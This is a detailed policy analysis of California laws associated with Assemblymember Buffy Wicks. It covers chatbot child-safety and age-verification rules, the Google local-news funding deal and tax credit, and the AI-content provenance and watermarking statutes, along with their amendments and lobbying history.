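An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. For a chatbot in an app, the operator determines age from the AB 1043 signal. If the signal can't establish the user's age, which is most likely when someone uses a web browser, the operator has to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed rules for that standard in May 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, the rules would allow facial age estimates, government identification, or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is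 a minor, but not a user's own statement of age.

As a result, someone who opens a chatbot in a browser may have to scan their face or show identification, while someone who opens the same chatbot as an app may need only the age entered when the phone was set up. The app method protects privacy better but is much easier to cheat.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must test it for specified harms to them, document the results and reduce the risks it finds. The harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The operator must also publish a child safety policy.

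Children's accounts start with notifications off and a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, through a linked account. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent harmful chatbot behavior, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively, or encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

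For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets the operator choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations. News coverage sometimes overstated these rules. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

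Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but only over the crisis rules, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful outputs. They can't sue over a skipped risk assessment or audit.

### The August amendments

SB 1119 changed substantially in its last two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as of July 1, when several terms were stricter.

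| Subject | Bill on July 1 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | By July 2027, then annually | Before each new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Independent audit | Annual | First by 2029, then generally every two years; operators with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Audit report | Full report to the attorney general | Summary to the attorney general; full report only for cause |
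| Memory of past chats | Deleted within 48 hours unless a parent consents | Off by default; may be on from age 16 if the operator has safeguards |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages only |

Amendments in mid-August added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. In another reversal, amendments on August 28, three days before the final vote, removed both that duty and punitive damages, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions (2026).

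In a letter of the same date, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. On August 31, O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, published a statement titled *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*. She endorsed the age checks, risk assessments, audits, crisis support and advertising limits. She also argued that AI is not social media and welcomed the legislators' effort to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory. She added that further study could "improve key provisions".

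Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor the week before the vote. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. The softer rules on memory and lawsuits suited OpenAI, but the timing doesn't prove that the company brought them about. Other companies had been pressing for changes since spring. In April, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state chamber of commerce and its allies, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless it was amended.

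The chamber's coalition thought the rules were too prescriptive. The American Innovators Network argued that they would be disproportionately costly for startups, a concern partly addressed by the delayed audits for smaller companies. OpenAI could adapt more easily because it already had parental controls and had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18.

Children Now and Encode supported the bills but asked for stronger terms, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that AB 2023 did too little. The bills had firmer support from, among others, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Los Angeles school district and CITED, the group that sponsored Wicks's AI labelling law, AB 853.

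After the final vote, Wicks said that the authors had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". That is true of the time limits, the list of harmful outputs and families' right to sue, but it is harder to say of the audits. The public will see only high-level summaries, and the attorney general needs cause to obtain a full report, so a poor audit could go unnoticed for a long time.

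### Wicks's share of the law

*A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Wicks as SB 1119's three authors. Padilla led on the bill that became law and had written its predecessor, SB 243. Bauer-Kahan contributed the list of harmful outputs through AB 1064 and chaired the Assembly committee that heard both 2026 bills.

Wicks was the lead author of AB 2023, which the Assembly passed 66 to 8 in May. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that her Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on May 13 and released it the next day, 12 to 3. The same committee passed SB 1119 in August, 11 to 1. On August 30, with both bills close to final passage, Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the Senate's inactive file. The Assembly passed SB 1119 the next day, 64 to 4, and the Senate accepted the changes 39 to 0. The floor votes suggest that neither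 bill needed much help from Wicks as committee chair.

Wicks's most distinctive contribution to Adam's Law was AB 1043, a bill she had passed the year before. AB 1064 was written to ban certain chatbots for minors, and SB 243 protected users whom an operator already knew to be minors. Because of AB 1043, SB 1119 could require operators to find out whether users were minors.

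## News payments and the labelling of AI-made content

In early 2023, soon after NetChoice sued over the design code, Wicks introduced AB 886, the California Journalism Preservation Act. It would have made the largest online platforms, including NetChoice members Google and Meta, pay for news. Advocates for publishers argued that search engines profit from links and snippets while the outlets that do the reporting close. California had lost a third of its newspapers since 2005, according to CalMatters (2025).

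The bill offered publishers two ways to get compensation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024). CalMatters reported that it would have required platforms to negotiate payments directly with news outlets. A second bill, Senator Steve Glazer's SB 1327, would have charged the platforms about $500 million a year in fees to fund a tax credit for employing local journalists.

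Zaidi (2024), who runs news partnerships at Google, set out the company's case against AB 886 in *Why the California Journalism Preservation Act is putting support of the news*. LAist reported that Google spent a record $11 million lobbying lawmakers against the two bills. Some supporters of aid for local news also disliked Wicks's approach. In *California's Closed-Door Deal & the Fight for Local Journalism*, Free Press notes that she partly modelled AB 886 on a bill in Congress that the group thought would entrench the biggest commercial publishers.

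### The settlement with Google

On August 21, 2024, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2024) announced an agreement with Google that replaced both bills. Reports of its size varied because they counted different things. The Markup (2024) reported that Google would pay $172 million and local journalism would get $175 million over five years. ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news* valued the whole deal at $250 million, including about $70 million from Google for an AI research program.

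The main new element was a fund for local news, with $70 million from the state and $55 million from Google. The other $50 million of the $175 million was Google's existing newsroom grants, which it agreed to continue at $10 million a year. Google's new money therefore averaged $11 million a year over five years, the same amount it had spent on lobbying. SB 1327 would have raised about 45 times as much each year, though from several companies.

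Publishers, journalists' unions and local news advocates, who had supported the bills, called the deal too modest. Wicks, who brokered it, said it was the best possible outcome given the technology industry's opposition. That is plausible but hard to test, because the full Senate never voted on AB 886. The Assembly had already passed the bill, and Anna Caballero's committee sent it to the Senate Rules Committee six days before the deal was announced.

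Google had agreed only to match what the state paid, which was another weakness in the deal and had little to do with the company's lobbying. In May 2025, facing a $12 billion deficit, Newsom proposed cutting the state's first-year contribution from $30 million to $10 million. A week later, Google reduced its contribution from $15 million to $10 million, leaving $20 million of the promised $45 million. CalMatters, which reported the cuts, disclosed that its chief executive had been involved in the deal as a board member of a publishers' group.

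Newsom's first budget proposal for 2026–27 included nothing for the program. Dudley (2026), in *California trying to save local newsroom jobs, again*, called the agreement "a spectacular bait and switch". Wicks told him the agreement was providing "way less than we had hoped for" but that she saw the money as "the floor, not the ceiling". The final budget added $20 million over two years, which Google agreed to match, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (2026). If Google matches it in full, the fund will have received $60 million over three years, compared with $85 million under the original schedule.

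The first plan put UC Berkeley's journalism school in charge of the fund, and the second gave the job to the State Library. The program ended up in the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, according to Rebuild Local News' *California Lawmakers Establish $20M Google Grant Partnership*. This is awkward because the money is meant for reporters who cover the governor, but an outside foundation runs the applications and selection, which reduces the risk of political favoritism.

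The first awards came on November 23, 2026, more than two years after the agreement. Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026) reports that 214 organizations shared the $18.75 million, an average of about $88,000 each. More than 60% of them had fewer than ten employees. Grants of this size can matter a great deal to such newsrooms, but they are one-time payments, so an editor can't safely rely on them to hire a permanent reporter. According to GO-Biz's *California Civic Media Program*, applications for the next round aren't expected to open until summer 2027.

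### The tax credit for local news

AB 2222, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, offers steadier support. Assemblymember Christopher Ward of San Diego introduced the bill, and Wicks was a joint author. The advocacy group Rebuild Local News sponsored it.

A qualifying news organization gets a tax credit of $20,000 a year for each of its first five full-time journalists and $15,000 for each one after that, with another $15,000 for a newly created job. The credit is refundable, so an outlet that owes less tax than the credit is worth receives the difference in cash. This makes it useful to nonprofits and to papers that lose money. The credit covers jobs from 2027 through 2031, although the first payments may not arrive until 2028.

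According to Rebuild Local News' *California’s Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026), the credit should provide more than $200 million over five years, which is more than was promised for the Google fund even before the cuts. The state will pay for it by ending corporate tax deductions for executive pay above $1 million. AB 2222 revives the tax credit in SB 1327 without the fee on platforms, so Google will contribute only to the extent that it, like other corporations, loses the deduction.

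LAist's *Newsom signs first-in-the-nation law to bolster struggling local news organizations* (2026) exaggerates the law's novelty, because New York, Illinois and New Mexico had already passed similar credits. Peck (2026), in *California invests in local news*, reports that Newsom wants changes to stop the credit from subsidizing hedge funds that own newspapers.

On the day of the June 2026 primary, Wicks told Dudley that "the decline of local news and the increase in AI slop" had made it hard to discuss complex policy in public. She found it "pretty alarming" that people were choosing candidates based on their Instagram feeds. By then she had spent more than two years on bills to show users where AI-made content came from.

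### AB 3211, the first labelling bill

Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024 and was its only author. The bill dealt with provenance data, information attached to an image, video or recording that shows how it was made and whether AI made or altered it. It would have required companies that offered AI generators to put watermarks in the metadata (descriptive information stored with a file) of the images, video and audio their systems produced. Large social media platforms would have had to label such content in a way users could easily understand, and makers of recording devices would have had to let users attach provenance data to genuine recordings.

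OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported the bill in letters that became public that August. The companies had earlier opposed it as "unworkable" and "overly burdensome", according to PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024). LegiScan's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) lists amendments on August 22 and 23, just before news of the letters. In its letter, quoted by TechRepublic, OpenAI stressed the value of new technology and standards.

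All three companies also belonged to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which had developed a way to attach signed provenance data to files. A law requiring such data would spread a system they had already helped to build, so their support was consistent with self-interest. It also showed that some of the companies the bill would regulate thought they could comply.

Despite this support, AB 3211 failed without a vote of the full Senate, so there is no roll call showing who would have opposed it. On August 31, 2024, the last day for votes that year, the bill went to the inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). The inactive file holds bills that are ready for a floor vote but nobody is bringing up.

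### From SB 942 to AB 853

In the same session the Legislature passed SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, by Senator Josh Becker. Wicks's committee had delayed its start date. The law covered only companies whose AI generators had more than a million monthly users. These companies had to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems made, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool to check whether a file came from their system. SB 942 did not require social media platforms to read the hidden mark or show it to anyone.

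AB 853, which Wicks introduced in 2025, filled that gap by amending Becker's law, and Becker signed on as a coauthor. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) quotes Wicks's reason for the bill, which is that AI allows "bad actors to create harmful content and spread disinformation". CITED argued that people increasingly can't tell AI-made content from real content and that this makes them trust all content less.

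Supporters of AB 853 included Consumer Reports, Transparency Coalition.ai and Truepic. Three industry groups opposed it: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association. The last of these argued that the state was legislating before the tools for compliance were widely available or even fully developed. The objection was weak for AI-made images, because OpenAI had announced in March 2025 that every image from GPT-4o would carry C2PA metadata. It was much stronger for cameras and recorders, as the committee's staff acknowledged, and Wicks agreed to delay the rules for those devices.

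Wicks's Appropriations Committee released AB 853 from the suspense file 11 to 0 on May 23, 2025, and the Assembly passed it 58 to 2 on June 2. The Senate passed an amended version 30 to 6 in September, and the Assembly approved the final text 60 to 4, according to LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025).

The September amendments weakened the bill considerably. Earlier drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), banned software designed mainly to remove the hidden marks, but the final text doesn't. The amendments also removed web browsers and advertising networks from the bill, and limited its rules on messaging to services that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once.

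Newsom signed AB 853 on October 13, 2025, the same day as AB 1043. In a message quoted in O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), he acknowledged concerns about putting the law into practice and encouraged legislators to pass a follow-up bill in 2026. They passed two, Wicks's AB 2713 and Becker's SB 1000, and he signed both on September 30, 2026.

### How a marked image reaches a user

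If someone asks an AI image generator for a photograph of a candidate taking a bribe, the law as amended requires the company behind the generator to put a hidden mark in the picture, as far as technically feasible. The mark contains the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the picture or altered an existing one. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and must work with recognized industry standards. The company does not have to mark a picture if the system has only cropped, sharpened or resized it, or made some other minor change.

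The person then posts the picture on a social network. From January 1, 2027, any social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform or stand-alone search engine with more than two million monthly users must check whether content carries provenance data. The platform may not knowingly strip that data from the picture if keeping it is technically feasible. This matters because a mark is useless if the platform deletes it during the upload.

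Next, the platform must clearly show users whether the picture carries provenance data, which AI system made it, and whether it has a digital signature, a cryptographic way of identifying who vouches for the information. Users must also be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link or in a download. They can also submit the picture to the free checking tool that the generator's company must provide.

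Wicks returned to the law in 2026 because of its download option. AB 853 let platforms meet the inspection duty by offering the picture with its data attached, and copyright owners feared that this would make piracy easier, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026). AB 2713 now lets platforms offer the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to something else, because someone could otherwise use the data from a real photograph to make a fake look authentic. The Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

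Manufacturers must set cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028 to add a hidden mark to photos and other recordings by default. The mark identifies the manufacturer and the device and gives the time of the recording. The requirement applies only as far as marking is technically feasible and complies with widely adopted standards.

From January 1, 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required marks. The word "knowingly" protects a site that hosts thousands of models and can't test them all, but it also gives the site little reason to look closely.

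The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day of violation counts separately for generator companies, platforms and device makers. At one violation a day, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Companies the size of Google or Meta could easily afford that, so the penalty will deter them only if courts count violations more strictly, for example by treating each image as a separate violation.

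### When the mark is missing or false

The person who made the bribery picture may be able to defeat the system with a screenshot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) warns that common screenshot tools, file compression and image editors such as Photoshop can strip watermarks relatively easily. If the watermark is removed before the picture reaches the platform, the platform has no mark to detect, and AB 853 doesn't require it to look for signs of AI in unmarked content.

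Someone can also falsely mark a real photograph as AI-made by feeding it into an AI system that adds a watermark but otherwise leaves it unchanged. A politician caught on camera could then cite the mark as evidence that the photograph is fake. People can already dismiss real recordings as AI-made, a problem legal scholars call the "liar's dividend", and false marks would make such denials more convincing.

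Other fakes will never have a mark. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home may be able to turn off the marking. The law also covers only images, video and audio, so an invented news article needs no mark, although Wicks's worries about AI slop and the loss of reporters apply equally to text.

SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so small generators are now covered too. It also dropped the requirement to let users add a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels mislead people by implying that anything without one is authentic.

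CITED welcomed the wider coverage but objected to losing the visible option, arguing that visible labels are still the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. A visible label can survive a screenshot, but SB 942 left it to the person making the content to add one, and someone trying to deceive voters would be unlikely to do so. Keeping that option would have helped honest users disclose their use of AI, but it would have done little about the bribery picture.

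Becker's point applies to hidden marks as well. Until most cameras and generators add them, a missing mark will be weak evidence of whether a picture is real. The law may be more useful for authenticating genuine pictures than for exposing fakes. A news photographer has good reason to keep the camera's mark intact, and an editor or reader could check it. Camera marks will be the slowest part of the system to arrive, because they depend on people replacing their phones and cameras after 2028.

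SB 942's duties took effect on August 2, 2026, to coincide with similar rules in the European Union. Neither Meta nor Google answered when a reporter asked the next day whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). SB 1000 took effect as soon as Newsom signed it. It blocks any lawsuit filed before then over conduct that the new text allows, according to the version published by CalMatters (2026). The duties that Wicks added for platforms and model-hosting sites begin on January 1, 2027, so prosecutors can't enforce them yet.
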